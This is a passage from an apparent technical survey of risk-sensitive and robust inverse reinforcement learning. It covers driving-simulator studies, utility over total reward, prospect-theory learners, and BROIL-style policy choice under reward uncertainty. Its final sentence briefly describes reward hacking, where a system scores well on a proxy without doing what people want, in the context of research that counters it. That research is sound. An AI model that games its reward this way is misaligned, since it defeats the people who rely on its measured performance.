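Singh and colleagues tested the method on ten people using a steering wheel and pedals in a commercial driving simulator. The task was to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the lead car randomly carried on, accelerated or slowed down (30% probability each), or changed lanes (10%). The researchers described the maneuvers to the participants but didn't reveal the probabilities.

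Each participant practiced for about a minute, then drove for one minute to provide training data and another minute for testing. The comparison model was a risk-neutral Boltzmann learner with the same six cost features and two-move horizon, and it used the true probabilities of the lead car's maneuvers.

The risk-sensitive learner predicted the distance between the cars better for all ten people, by an average of about 11%. For the most cautious driver, who stayed about six car lengths back, its error was 22% lower. In the envelope inferred for this driver, the probability that the lead car would slow down was between 0.5 and 0.85, while the true probability was 0.3.

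Singh and colleagues classify one driver, who followed at about three car lengths, as risk-neutral. The envelope inferred for this driver was narrow and showed no clear bias. The risk-neutral and risk-sensitive learners did about equally well, differing by 2.6%, as one would expect because the risk-neutral model is a special case of the risk-sensitive one.

The biggest practical difference between the two learners appeared when the cautious driver was less than four car lengths behind the other car and a sudden slowdown could have caused a crash. The driver braked, and the risk-sensitive learner had assigned braking a probability of about 0.89. The risk-neutral learner spread its probability over many maneuvers, and those it rated most likely would have brought the cars even closer together.

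The results are less clear about the cause of the caution. A person who is only averse to risk never treats an uncertain cost as lower than its average, so their envelope must contain the true probabilities, but the range from 0.5 to 0.85 excludes the true value of 0.3. If the driver had to pay a fee whenever the lead car did not slow down, they would pay it 70% of the time on average but act as if the chance were at most 50%. Aversion to risk can't produce this optimism about the fee.

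The simplest explanation is that the driver overestimated how often the lead car slowed down, and perhaps disliked the risk as well. The range comes from a single minute of driving, so it could also be wrong. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have been uncertain about the probabilities or learned them during practice. They could have tested this by telling participants the true probabilities and fitting the envelope again. If the range had moved down to include 0.3, at least part of the driver's large gap would have been due to error.

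Another useful comparison would be with a learner that assumes each driver is risk-neutral but fits one set of mistaken probabilities to them. The risk-neutral learner in the experiment had to use the true probabilities, so the 22% gain could come from modeling the driver's beliefs, their caution or both.

### Why different cost weights were not enough

A risk-neutral learner might still account for caution by penalizing closeness more heavily, just as the learner in the S-versus-R example did by assigning failure a worse value. Singh and colleagues compared the fitted weights for two drivers to see whether this had worked.

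| Feature | Most cautious driver, risk-sensitive | Most cautious driver, risk-neutral | Second driver, risk-sensitive | Second driver, risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being too close | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Being too far behind | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Difference in speed | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Jerky acceleration | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

For the most cautious driver, the two learners fitted similar weights, but the one with the envelope predicted much better. The risk-neutral learner could have fitted a higher penalty for closeness, but its best fit put that penalty at about half the other learner's value. This is probably because a cost weight applies whatever the lead car does, so increasing it makes the model back away in every situation. The envelope can make one of the lead car's maneuvers count for more without affecting the others.

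For the second driver, the risk-neutral learner did change the weights, giving closeness about two and a half times as much weight as the other learner did and falling behind about a third as much. Its predictions of the distance between the cars were still about 13% worse. Singh and colleagues conclude that a learner needs both cost weights and a risk measure. Their evidence supports this for these six features, but a richer set might have let the risk-neutral learner imitate the driver more closely.

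The second driver's envelope is also hard to interpret. It assigns a very low probability to the lead car slowing down and a wide range of probabilities to its accelerating, yet this driver often braked in advance. Singh and colleagues attribute the braking to uncertainty about acceleration, but asking the driver would be a better way to find out the reason.

### Where the method overfitted

The risk-neutral learner did clearly better than the risk-sensitive learner at four moments in the cautious driver's test minute. At one of them, the driver accelerated to close a large gap, and the risk-sensitive learner predicted a gentler acceleration. At two others, it predicted braking about one decision too early. At the fourth, near the end of the test, it predicted weaker braking than the driver used.

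Singh and colleagues trace all four mistakes to the envelope, which allowed too wide a range of probabilities for slowing down and too low a probability for accelerating. They describe this as slight overfitting and expect more training data to reduce it. The cars were five or six car lengths apart each time, so little was at stake. That is reassuring for collision avoidance, but less so for a helper that copies the driver's style, because it would brake early and fall behind where the driver wouldn't.

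### Choosing maneuvers that reveal more

Many demonstrations give the learner no new information. In the gap example, a second four-second gap in the same situation would rule out only the probabilities that the first had already ruled out. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a robot is often the source of the uncertainty that people react to, so it can choose actions that reveal more about those people.

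Each demonstration cuts the envelope from a direction that depends on how bad the person's action would be under each outcome. Before its next move, the robot predicts which cut directions each option could lead to and compares them with the directions of earlier cuts. It then picks a move at random, favoring those likely to lead to cuts from new directions. Because the person's envelope is not yet known, the robot's predictions assume that the person could respond with any available action.

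Chen and colleagues tested this on six simulated people, repeating each test 30 times. The method reduced prediction errors faster than random sampling, and its results varied less from one run to the next. This consistency matters when a robot has only a short time with each person, such as when it works alongside different people in a factory.

The evidence from human drivers is much weaker. Chen and colleagues didn't compare the two methods directly on people, because participants tend to change their driving style between sessions. Instead, they recorded one session with a randomly behaving lead car and looked for the moments that narrowed the envelope. The most informative moment came when a risk-seeking participant maintained speed for about four seconds while the gap shrank rapidly. The active method would have favored acceleration by the lead car at that point, with a probability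 of 42%, only slightly above its usual rate.

The method also assumes that the person's envelope stays fixed, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people adjust their assessments as they observe more. Active learning can cause such an adjustment. If the robot slows down more often to study the driver behind it, that driver has good reason to expect more slowing and leave a longer gap. The robot may then record caution that its own experiment caused. Slowing down to see how someone reacts could also cause an accident on a real road.

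### Later work

Recent methods often include a risk measure without inferring it from the demonstrator. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2025) infers a probability distribution for each reward instead of a single number, so the learner can distinguish two actions with the same average reward but different chances of a very bad result. The engineer fixes the risk measure in advance, and in most of the paper's experiments it is the average over the worst 5% of outcomes. Anyone who judged options by that measure would value R at zero. If a demonstrator picked R over a guaranteed 8, the learner could explain the choice only by changing the rewards, which repeats the risk-neutral learner's mistake in the opposite direction.

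*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses CVaR to choose a policy after learning rewards from people's comparisons, some of which may be corrupted. The model assumes that, apart from noise and corruption, a comparison depends only on the rewards of the two courses of action. Under this assumption, the comparisons contain no information about the person's risk attitude, so the engineer has to choose a value for a. Tung and colleagues similarly point out that earlier CVaR methods make the robot plan cautiously but don't model the caution of the people it learns from.

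Liu and colleagues do infer the attitude, and from a wider class than the coherent measures. Their measures weigh each outcome by its rank from best to worst. The class includes CVaR, but also measures that fail the four conditions, such as the loss that a person exceeds only 5% of the time, or the spread between good and bad results. The class can therefore describe people whom Singh and colleagues' model cannot. But if different measures rank all the available options the same way, a person's choices between those options can't distinguish the measures. This is one reason why the method uses a short list of distinct attitudes to choose from.

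A weight that depends only on rank can't represent a mistaken belief about a particular event. If slowing down and accelerating are equally likely and equally bad, the model must treat them alike, while Singh and colleagues' envelope can treat slowing down as more likely. This matters less in Liu and colleagues' investment questions because each question gives the chance of every loss. If the same model were applied to drivers who had to guess how often the car ahead slows down, it would have to attribute some of their wrong guesses to their attitude to risk.

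## Inferring a utility over total reward in sequential tasks

People may take more risk when they have already earned some reward. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) imagine a choice between a guaranteed 50 euros and a gamble that pays either 150 euros or nothing. They expect most people to gamble if they have already earned 1,000 euros in the same task, and to take the 50 if they have earned nothing. A coherent risk measure can't produce this switch, because money already earned doesn't affect how it ranks the two options.

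A concave utility function can explain a person's caution if it applies to their total reward. Suppose a gamble pays half the time and utility is the square root of the total.

| Already earned | Utility of taking 50 | Average utility of gambling | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.07 | 6.12 | Takes the 50 |
| 1,000 | 32.40 | 32.77 | Gambles |

### Keeping the task apart from the risk attitude

Lazzati and Metelli describe a person by two functions. A reward function r gives what each step of the task earns, and a utility function U gives what the final total is worth to the person. Over a task of H steps, the person follows the policy that maximizes the average of

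U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H).

If U is linear, the demonstrator is risk-neutral, as ordinary IRL assumes. A learner that infers only a reward function has to explain caution by changing the rewards, as in Case 2. If it infers U separately, the reward function can still describe the task, and the learner can apply the same U to a different task.

A 2024 model by Cao and colleagues applies utility to each payoff, which is different from applying it to the total. Suppose someone with the utility function x^(1−r), where r = 0.8, chooses between S and R 100 times. They prefer S in a single round if they start with nothing. But if they count their earlier winnings, they prefer R once they have 8, so they should pick R in almost every round. The utility function −exp(−ax) can explain a preference for S at any total, but only if a is above about 0.15. Someone with that utility function would refuse a coin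 flip between losing 5 and winning any amount, even if they already had 800.

A person who picks S in 95 of 100 rounds is therefore probably treating each round as a separate task, if their choices reflect an attitude to risk at all. The engineer has to decide where a task begins and ends before fitting the model, and that decision can greatly change the inferred utility function.

### Why the same state yields different actions

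A standard learner models choices as depending only on the current state. Suppose a person reaches the 50-euro choice many times, having earned 1,000 euros beforehand in half the visits and nothing in the other half, and always chooses as in the table. In data that omits the earnings, the person gambles in half of the visits. If the learner is given the payoffs, it infers that β is zero, meaning that the person chooses at random. If β is fixed and the learner infers the payoffs, it infers that the two options are equally good. Either way, it assigns each option a 50% probability on the next visit, even though the person's earnings fully determine the choice.

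The engineer could add the earnings to the state and run the standard learner again only if the reward function were known, because the learner needs it to calculate the earnings. In ordinary IRL it is unknown. Lazzati and Metelli point out that the state would then have to include the whole history of states and actions, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the task.

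### Planning with a running total

To work out what a person with a given U should do, they use a planning method by Bäuerle and Rieder, which pairs each state with the reward accumulated so far:

1. Start with the last step. For every pair of a state and a running total, calculate the utility of the final total after each action, and record the best action.
2. Move back one step. The value of an action is now the average value of the pairs it could lead to.
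3. Repeat until the first step, where the running total is zero.

A game that Lazzati and Metelli gave their participants shows how the total reward affects the plan. The player starts at the second of four levels (Low, Medium, High and Top) and makes five moves. Staying put pays 30 euros at Medium, 100 at High and 500 at Top. Trying to climb pays nothing and succeeds one time in three. Cashing in pays twice as much as staying but carries a one-in-five risk of dropping a level. On the final move, dropping a level no longer matters, so everyone should cash in.

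Consider a player at High with two moves left.

| Next move | Earnings from the last two moves | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 300 for certain | 300 |
| Cash in | 400 (80%) or 260 (20%) | 372 |
| Climb | 1,000 (one third) or 200 (two thirds) | 467 |

A player whose utility is the logarithm of their total reward should cash in if they have earned nothing so far, but climb if they already have 1,000 euros.

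When a task has many different rewards, the number of possible totals can also grow exponentially. Lazzati and Metelli therefore round the rewards to a grid, which keeps the calculation manageable but introduces a small error. In this game, rounding to the nearest 10 euros introduces no error and leaves at most 501 totals to track.

### Three learning problems

An engineer using this model may know the reward function and want to infer the utility function, know the utility function and want to infer the reward function, or know neither. Ordinary IRL assumes a linear utility and infers the reward. Lazzati and Metelli solve the case where the reward is known, which they call utility learning, and leave inferring both to future work.

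An engineer can realistically know the reward when the task pays money, but much less so for driving, where the engineer would need to know how many lost minutes are as bad as a collision. If the engineer sets the collision penalty too low, the learner will attribute the driver's stronger dislike of collisions to a concave utility function. The model also assumes that the driver knows the true odds and never acts by mistake, so the learner may also attribute the effects of a false belief about braking to the curvature of the utility function.

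### What one environment leaves open

Even when the reward is known and the person makes no slips, behavior in a single environment usually fits many utility functions. On the earlier scale, where a reward of 0 has a utility of 0 and a reward of 10 has a utility of 1, a preference for S shows only that the utility of 8 is at least 0.9. Lazzati and Metelli call the functions that fit the behavior the feasible set, and prove that functions in this set can predict different behavior when the odds or the rewards change.

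In one of their examples, here with the payoffs multiplied by 100, a person turns down an even chance of 25 or 75 in favor of an option that is equally likely to pay 0, 25, 75 or 100. This shows only that the utility of 100 is at least the utilities of 25 and 75 added together. Two functions that meet this condition are:

| Payoff | 0 | 25 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First utility function | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.99 |
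| Second utility function | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.99 |

If we replace the rejected option with a 30% chance of 100 and otherwise nothing, the new option has an average utility of about 0.60 under both functions. The option the person chose before is worth about 0.51 under the first function and 0.75 under the second, so only the first function predicts that the person will switch.

The ambiguity can do harm even if nothing changes. In another example, a person chooses a certain 50 over a 9% chance of 100. One feasible utility function rates the two options as equal, so a helper that adopted it might take the gamble. Under another feasible function, 50 is almost as good as 100, and taking the gamble gives up about nine tenths of the value of the certain 50.

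Demonstrations in several environments narrow the set of possible utility functions, because the same function has to fit all of them. If the person picks S when R fails 10% of the time but R when it fails 5% of the time, the utility of 8 must lie between 0.90 and 0.95. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the utility function is fully determined if the learner sees every optimal policy in every possible environment with the same states, actions and number of steps. Their proof uses the odds at which the person is indifferent between a certain total and a gamble on a higher or lower one. No real person can provide that much data, so the theorem shows what is possible in principle and doesn't establish how many environments are enough.

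### Two algorithms

CATY-UL checks whether a candidate utility function fits. It takes demonstrations from one or more environments and does the following:

1. Sample each environment to estimate where every action leads.
2. Estimate how often the person finished with each total, and calculate the average utility of those totals under the candidate.
3. Plan with a running total to find the highest average utility that any policy could achieve under the candidate.
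4. Subtract the person's average from this maximum, add up the shortfalls across environments, and accept the candidate if the sum is within a chosen tolerance.

Suppose CATY-UL treats each choice between S and R as a separate task, and the person picks S 95% of the time. A candidate that gives 8 a utility of 0.91 has a shortfall of 0.0005, and one that gives it 0.85 has a shortfall of 0.0475. With a tolerance of 0.01, CATY-UL accepts the first and rejects the second. But it also accepts the square-root curve, whose shortfall is about 0.005, even though R is the better choice under that curve. A tolerance large enough to allow for occasional mistakes can therefore admit utility functions under which the person nearly always makes the wrong choice.

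TRACTOR-UL produces a utility function instead of judging one:

1. Start with any increasing curve.
2. Plan the best policy for that curve in each environment, and simulate it to see how often it reaches each total.
3. Lower the curve at totals that this policy reaches more often than the person does, and raise it at totals that the person reaches more often.
4. Replace the result with the nearest curve that never falls and is nowhere steeper than a set limit.
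5. Repeat, then average all the curves.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with enough data, both algorithms work to within a chosen error. Under their bound, halving that error for TRACTOR-UL takes about 16 times as many demonstrations. The final curve is guaranteed to nearly fit the behavior, but it may not be the person's own. When they ran TRACTOR-UL on one participant's answers, using three different starting curves, the final curves had similar shapes but different positions. In simulations with up to 1,000 states or 20 environments, the number of repetitions needed rose with the number of environments but not with their size.

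### Fifteen people and a five-move game

Fifteen members of the researchers' laboratory took part. They knew all the rules and payoffs of the game and described what they would do in 33 situations that differed in the level, the move and the money already earned. Ten of the 15 gave answers that depended on how much they had already earned.

Lazzati and Metelli treat this as support for their model, but slips could produce the same count. Thirty of the questions repeated a level and move with a different amount of money in hand. Someone who meant to ignore the money but slipped on one answer in 20 would still have a nearly 80% chance of giving at least one answer that didn't match. Repeating some of the questions unchanged would have shown how often the participants slipped.

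They also compared four utility functions by measuring how far each participant's plan fell short of the best plan under each function. One was a curve fitted separately to each participant's answers to eight questions about one-off gambles.

| Utility function | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| Square root (risk-averse) | 13% |
| Personal curve | 22% |
| Straight line (risk-neutral) | 28% |
| Square (risk-seeking) | 45% |

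This measure favors concave curves such as the square root, which appears to fit best. Suppose a player finishes with a guaranteed 60 euros when a guaranteed 100 was available. This mistake doesn't involve risk, yet the shortfall is 40% with the straight line, 23% with the square root and 64% with the square. Converting every participant's straight-line shortfall in this way gives averages of about 16% for the square root and 44% for the square, close to the actual 13% and 45%. The table is therefore weak evidence that the participants were risk-averse.

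The personal curves did worse than the square root for 12 of the 15 people. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people can't carry their attitude to risk from one-off gambles into a series of decisions, and that the square root may happen to suit this game. For two participants, all four functions had a shortfall of 1% or less, so we can learn almost nothing about their attitude to risk from the game.

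### Removing the randomness

Lazzati and Metelli also prove that the utility function has no effect on the best policy when nothing in the environment is random. Each course of action then leads to one certain total reward. Any utility function that rises with the total ranks those totals in the same order, so a cautious person and a bold one should behave identically.

An engineer can turn this into a test by letting the person see in advance what will happen. In the S-versus-R example, the engineer draws R's result beforehand and announces that it will pay 10 this time. For the driver, a simulator could display when and how hard the car ahead will brake. Unlike Oprea's riskless mirrors, which replaced a gamble with its average, this test keeps the real outcomes and removes only the uncertainty about them. If the person still picks S, or still keeps a four-second gap when two seconds would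 clearly be enough, their attitude to risk can't be the reason.

The test gives little evidence about the reason. The driver may be acting out of habit, or may dislike being close to another car, in which case the engineer's reward function is incomplete and the gap is not a mistake. The driver may also not believe the announcement, so the engineer should ask what the driver expects before drawing any conclusion.

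If the caution disappears, the result is even less specific. Of the seven explanations for picking S, only a slip or habit would lead the person to turn down a certain 10. Someone with a concave utility function will take it, and so will someone who wrongly believed that R fails a quarter of the time, because the announcement makes the odds irrelevant. A driver who overestimates hard braking will close the gap once the display shows when it will happen. The engineer then knows that uncertainty caused the caution, but still has to find out whether the person judged the odds correctly.

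Removing the randomness from a task can also change the best action. A risk-neutral driver may need a longer gap when braking is unpredictable than when it is predictable. The engineer should therefore compare the person's behavior with the best policy for the new version of the task, rather than count every change as evidence of risk aversion.

### Reacting to surprises instead of totals

Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, developed a model in which earlier winnings don't matter. It takes the curve for gains and losses from prospect theory and applies it to surprises. A surprise is the difference between what a step brings, including the prospects it opens up, and what the person expected. The person learns by trial and error, changing the value of an action after each surprise:

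new value = old value + α × v(surprise),

where α sets the speed of learning and v is the prospect-theory curve. The value settles when good and bad surprises balance after v has weighted them.

Suppose disappointments count k times as much as pleasant surprises of the same size. The settled value z of R then satisfies 0.9 × (10 − z) = 0.1 × k × z. With k = 2.25, Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of loss aversion, R is worth exactly 8, the same as S. With k = 3, it is worth 7.5, so the person prefers S in every round, however much they have already won. With k = 2.25, the 150-euro gamble at even odds is worth about 46 euros, so the person takes the certain 50 euros whether or not they already have 1,000 euros.

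The learner assumes that the person picks actions by the Boltzmann model, using these values. It starts with a guess at the curve's parameters, computes the resulting policy, and adjusts the parameters in the direction that makes the observed actions more probable. Ratliff and Mazumdar show how to calculate that direction. The original prospect-theory curve can be infinitely steep at the point between gains and losses, which makes the calculation slow and unreliable, so they use a slightly altered curve that avoids this problem.

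The method was tested on simulated people crossing a grid with rewarding and harmful squares, where 7% of moves went in an unintended direction. After 1,000 recorded journeys, the policies learned with the altered curve differed from the true ones by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the wrong type of curve and 10,000 journeys, the difference was about 0.05, yet the learner still predicted the most likely route correctly. A learner can therefore predict someone's route correctly and still be wrong about their attitude to risk.

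For a more realistic test, they used Uber travel times and surge prices from Washington, D.C., to model a passenger who can accept the current price or wait for a better one. The learned policies were again close to the true ones, and passengers who were more averse to losses were more likely to take the ride immediately. The prices and travel times were real but the passengers were simulated, so this test doesn't show that the model describes people. The journal version, Ratliff and Mazumdar (2019), reports only the grid world test.

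### Choosing between the models

A utility over total reward suits tasks with a clear end and a result that people keep track of, such as the money left after a game. Inferring it requires known rewards, demonstrations from several environments, and a person who rarely makes mistakes. The surprise model suits people who judge each event against what they expected. It allows for mistakes and has only a few parameters to fit, but it will be wrong about anyone who takes more risks as their winnings grow.

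A helper that only has to imitate the person in the same environment may not need either model. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) prove in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* that a policy based on the current state, the step and the running total of reward can exactly reproduce the person's distribution of totals. When the reward is known, their simplest algorithm rounds the totals and counts how often the person took each action at each combination of state, step and total. Matching the distribution preserves the person's caution without explaining it, so the helper also copies mistakes and has no guidance when the environment changes.

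An engineer who does need a model can test which one fits by changing how much the person has already earned and offering the same choice again. Of the four people who repeated Holt and Laury's list after a large win, three made the same choices as before, which fits the surprise model, and one became bolder, which fits a square-root utility over the total.

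## Choosing a policy when the cause of the caution is unsettled

An engineer may run every available test and still not know why the demonstrator prefers S, the certain 8, to R, the gamble on 10. The helper has to choose anyway. Picking S may repeat a mistake, but picking R may expose the demonstrator to a risk they wanted to avoid.

### When switching pays

Suppose only two explanations remain. If S is an error, switching to R gains 1 on average. The other explanation is that failure really is worth −39.4, the value that a Boltzmann learner with β = 1 inferred from the 95 choices of S. R is then worth only 5.06, and switching loses about 2.94. Let q be the probability that the caution is deliberate. The average gain from switching is

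(1 − q) × 1 − q × 2.94,

which is positive only if q is below 1/3.94, or about 25%. The helper should therefore stay with S even if the caution is twice as likely to be a mistake as to be deliberate.

The threshold depends on how much a deliberately cautious person would lose. The table also covers other values of β and people with concave utility, whose loss is the difference between 8 and the certain sum they value as much as R.

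| Why the person is deliberately cautious | Loss from switching | Switch only if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| Costly failure, inferred with β = 0.5 | 5.89 | 15% |
| Costly failure, inferred with β = 1 | 2.94 | 25% |
| Costly failure, inferred with β = 10 | 0.29 | 77% |
| Concave utility, r = 0.8 | 2.10 | 32% |
| Concave utility, r = 0.6 | 0.32 | 76% |

The engineer can't estimate q from choices of S alone, because both deliberate caution and error can explain them, but could estimate it from how similar people behave. Suppose 100 people pick S, and 80 of them switch to R once they know the odds. If the engineer counts the other 20 as deliberately cautious, q is about 20% for the next person who picks S, so switching is better on average. But a helper that switched for all 100 would make the 20 cautious people worse off by a total of 59, while the 80 mistaken people would gain a total of 80.

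### Three meanings of "robust"

Several research groups have developed methods they call robust IRL, but these methods address different problems. Some resist bad demonstrations, some allow for differences between the demonstrator's environment and the learner's, and some look for a policy that does reasonably well under every reward function that is still plausible. Only the last kind directly addresses the choice between S and R, but all of them affect how the learner treats a person's caution.

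### Filtering out bad demonstrations

*Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise* (Zheng, Liu and Ni, 2014) assumes that most demonstrations are nearly optimal and a few are badly wrong. It gives each action its own reliability, a number between 0 and 1 that replaces β in the Boltzmann model.

The prior over reliability has a sharp peak at 1 and a long tail, so the learner treats most actions as reliable by default but can treat a few as very unreliable. The algorithm alternates between estimating each action's reliability from the current reward estimates and re-estimating the rewards while largely ignoring the unreliable actions.

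In simulated grids where 10% of the journeys were anomalous, this method recovered the rewards more accurately than ordinary Bayesian IRL. Zheng and colleagues also applied it to more than 3,000 taxi trips in Shenzhen. About 10% of the training trips were obvious detours or trips without a passenger, and the method improved predictions of how drivers carry passengers.

Zheng and colleagues count it as noise when a driver looks for a passenger or takes a detour to raise the fare, though neither is a mistake. This makes sense if the aim is to learn efficient routes, but it is a problem for a learner that needs to preserve caution, because precautions can be as rare as mistakes.

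Suppose a driver crosses a bridge on 95 days and takes a longer road on the five days when the bridge is icy, but the data don't include ice. If the learned rewards make the longer road worth 5 less, the driver would take it with a probability of 0.7% at a reliability of 1 and 38% at a reliability of 0.1. The lower reliability makes the detour 56 times as probable, which outweighs a prior that favors full reliability by at most about ten to one. The filter therefore treats the detours as noise, and a helper trained on the remaining data will cross the bridge even when it is icy.

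The same filter keeps steady caution. When someone picks S 95 times in 100, the rewards adjust to explain S, and the five choices of R become the outliers. The filter therefore keeps or discards caution based on how often the person had to exercise it, regardless of whether they meant it. An engineer can check whether the discarded actions cluster on days that have something in common, such as freezing temperatures, as precautions should. Slips should be scattered across ordinary days.

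### Allowing for a different environment

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study a learner whose actions have different effects from the demonstrator's, such as a car with different brakes. To measure the mismatch d, they add up the absolute differences between the two sets of next-state probabilities for each state and action, and take the largest sum. They prove that the mismatch costs the learner at most

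γ × R_max × d / (1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor and R_max is the largest reward or penalty in any state. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, a one-point change in the odds of a two-outcome action gives d = 0.02. The possible loss is then 1.8, when the highest possible total is 10.

One of their examples shows how the harm can arise. The demonstrator's best action usually leads to a good state but sometimes, through bad luck, to a bad one. In the learner's environment, the same action always leads to the good state. The standard learner tries to visit each state as often as the demonstrator did, so if bad luck put the demonstrator in the bad state 10% of the time, the learner will deliberately go there 10% of the time.

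Viano and colleagues train the learner against an imaginary opponent that sometimes takes control and makes the worst available move. The learner can then attribute the demonstrator's bad outcomes to the opponent, and in this example it finds the best policy. In grid-world tests, the standard method did worse as the mismatch grew, while the robust method stayed closer to the performance of a learner given the true rewards. With little mismatch, the robust method sometimes did slightly worse, which they attribute to excessive conservatism.

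The opponent makes the learner more careful, but how much more depends on the engineer's uncertainty about the environment, not on the demonstrator's attitude to risk. The method also cannot represent why the demonstrator is cautious. If a driver keeps a four-second gap because of worn brakes, the learner still tries to match that gap, even if its own brakes are new.

### Bounding how much a policy could lose

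The third kind of robust IRL accepts that several reward functions remain plausible. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate how badly a policy might do given this uncertainty. For a policy π and a reward function w, they define the loss as

loss(π, w) = (best possible average total under w) − (average total of π under w).

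The comparison is with the best policy for the demonstrator's reward function, not with the demonstrator's own behavior, which may contain slips. The method has three steps:

1. Use Bayesian IRL to draw many reward functions, with those that fit the demonstrations better appearing more often.
2. Calculate the policy's loss under each one.
3. Sort the losses and read off a high percentile, with a small allowance for sampling error. With 1,000 independent draws, the 95th percentile would be about the 950th loss, but the method takes the 961st, to be 95% confident of not underestimating it.

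This percentile is called the value at risk. Brown and Niekum prefer it to the absolute worst case, which often comes from a reward function that the demonstrations make very unlikely. In a companion paper, *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2017), they imagine a hospital robot that lifts patients out of bed. An experienced person would demonstrate the lift before the robot lifted someone with an unusual back injury. The robot would use the demonstrations to bound the loss of its factory policy, and if the bound was too high, it would improve the policy or request more demonstrations.

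In 200 random grid worlds, one demonstration was enough for a 95th-percentile bound that held 98% of the time. An earlier theoretical guarantee would have required 23,146 demonstrations for an equally tight bound.

Brown and Niekum also compared three policies in a driving simulator after a single demonstration of safe driving. One policy avoided collisions but preferred the right lane, another ignored other cars, and the third tried to hit them. The value-at-risk bound ranked them in that order. A worst-case bound, which compared how often each policy and the demonstrator used each lane or collided, ranked the collision-avoiding policy last. The demonstrator had changed lanes at random, so the difference in lane use was larger than the difference in collisions. A learner that measures similarity by such frequencies can miss the rare events that a cautious driver cares about most.

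For the choice between S and R, the 95th-percentile rule is stricter than the average. If q is 10%, R has a value at risk of 2.94 and S has one of 1, so the rule picks S. It switches to R only when q falls below 5%, where R's value at risk drops to zero. That drop would happen even if the loss from failure under the deliberate explanation were a million, because value at risk ignores how bad the outcomes beyond the percentile are.

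The break-even value of q also depends on how the rewards are scaled. Brown and Niekum rescale every reward function so that the absolute values of its weights sum to one. Suppose the weights are the values of the three possible results. The error explanation has weights of 8, 10 and 0, which sum to 18, so the gain of 1 shrinks to 0.056. The deliberate explanation has weights of 8, 10 and −39.4, so the loss of 2.94 shrinks to 0.051. The break-even value then rises from 25% to 52%, although nothing about the person has changed. An engineer who knows that success is worth 10 should keep that value fixed instead of rescaling.

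### Trading the average against the worst cases

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use the plausible reward functions to choose a policy. Their method, BROIL, maximizes

λ × (average score) + (1 − λ) × (CVaR of the score),

where both terms cover the plausible reward functions. The score is either the policy's average total reward or the margin by which it beats the demonstrator. With λ = 1 only the average matters, and with λ = 0 only the worst cases do. Unlike value at risk, CVaR takes account of how bad those cases are.

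Suppose again that q is 10%, and let CVaR cover the worst 5% of cases. S scores 8 both on average and in those worst cases, while R scores 8.61 and 5.06 respectively. If the score is total reward, BROIL picks R only when λ is above 0.83. Here λ sets how cautious the helper should be about its own uncertainty. It doesn't describe the demonstrator's attitude to risk, which Brown and colleagues don't try to match.

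Rules that consider only the worst case ignore q, and they give different answers depending on what they measure.

| What the rule optimizes in the worst case | How often it picks R |
|---|---|
| Total reward | Never |
| Margin over the demonstrator | 5% of the time, as the demonstrator does |
| Loss compared with the best policy | 25% of the time |

The rule in the last row picks R with probability 25% because that rate loses about 0.75 under either explanation, and any other rate would lose more under one of them. All three rules can lose a lot. For example, if q is only 1%, a helper that always picks S loses an average of 0.96 per choice.

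Brown and colleagues found a similar disagreement in a small grid with red and white cells. The demonstrator avoided red, but the demonstration didn't cover one corner, where the shortest way out led through red cells. When BROIL maximized the margin over the demonstrator with a low λ, it avoided red completely. When it maximized total reward with λ = 0, it took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells might also carry a penalty and a detour crosses more of them. So a robust policy can drop a precaution that the demonstrator took.

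In another test, the task was to decide when to replace machine parts in a factory. Doing nothing was cheap on average but had a small chance of being very costly, especially for old machines. With λ = 1 the policy never replaced parts, and with λ = 0 it always replaced the oldest and sometimes replaced newer ones. Intermediate values of λ greatly improved the worst 1% of cases and raised the average cost only slightly.

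### Later methods

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extended BROIL to continuous tasks in which the learner doesn't know the effects of its actions in advance.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider a learner that must act in a new environment when many reward functions fit the observed behavior. They find that picking any one of them is too optimistic and that preparing for the worst can be too conservative, so they minimize the average loss, which is the same as planning for the average reward function. Under this rule, at q = 10%, the average value of failure is −3.94, so R is worth 8.61 and the helper picks it.

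The choice of policy depends on the prior. Lazzati and Metelli show that a popular prior, which treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, makes some policies more likely than others before any behavior is observed. They propose priors without this bias. Those are sensible when no other information is available, but an engineer who has evidence about how people treat risk should use that evidence.

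Similar rules now appear in work on RLHF. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a single formula for acting cautiously on an uncertain reward r:

effective reward = −k × log(average of exp(−r/k)).

When k is large, the effective reward is close to the average reward, and when k is small, it is close to the worst case. If the uncertainty is normally distributed, the effective reward equals the mean minus variance/(2k). At q = 10%, R has an effective reward of 7.2 with k = 1, so the helper picks S. With k = 10, it rises to 8.5, and the helper picks R. In RLHF, k is the strength of the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point, so adjusting that penalty also changes how the model handles uncertain rewards.

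*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a worst-case rule to counter reward hacking, where a system scores well on an imperfect measure without doing what people want. Its policies were more stable and had better worst-case performance than those from earlier methods.

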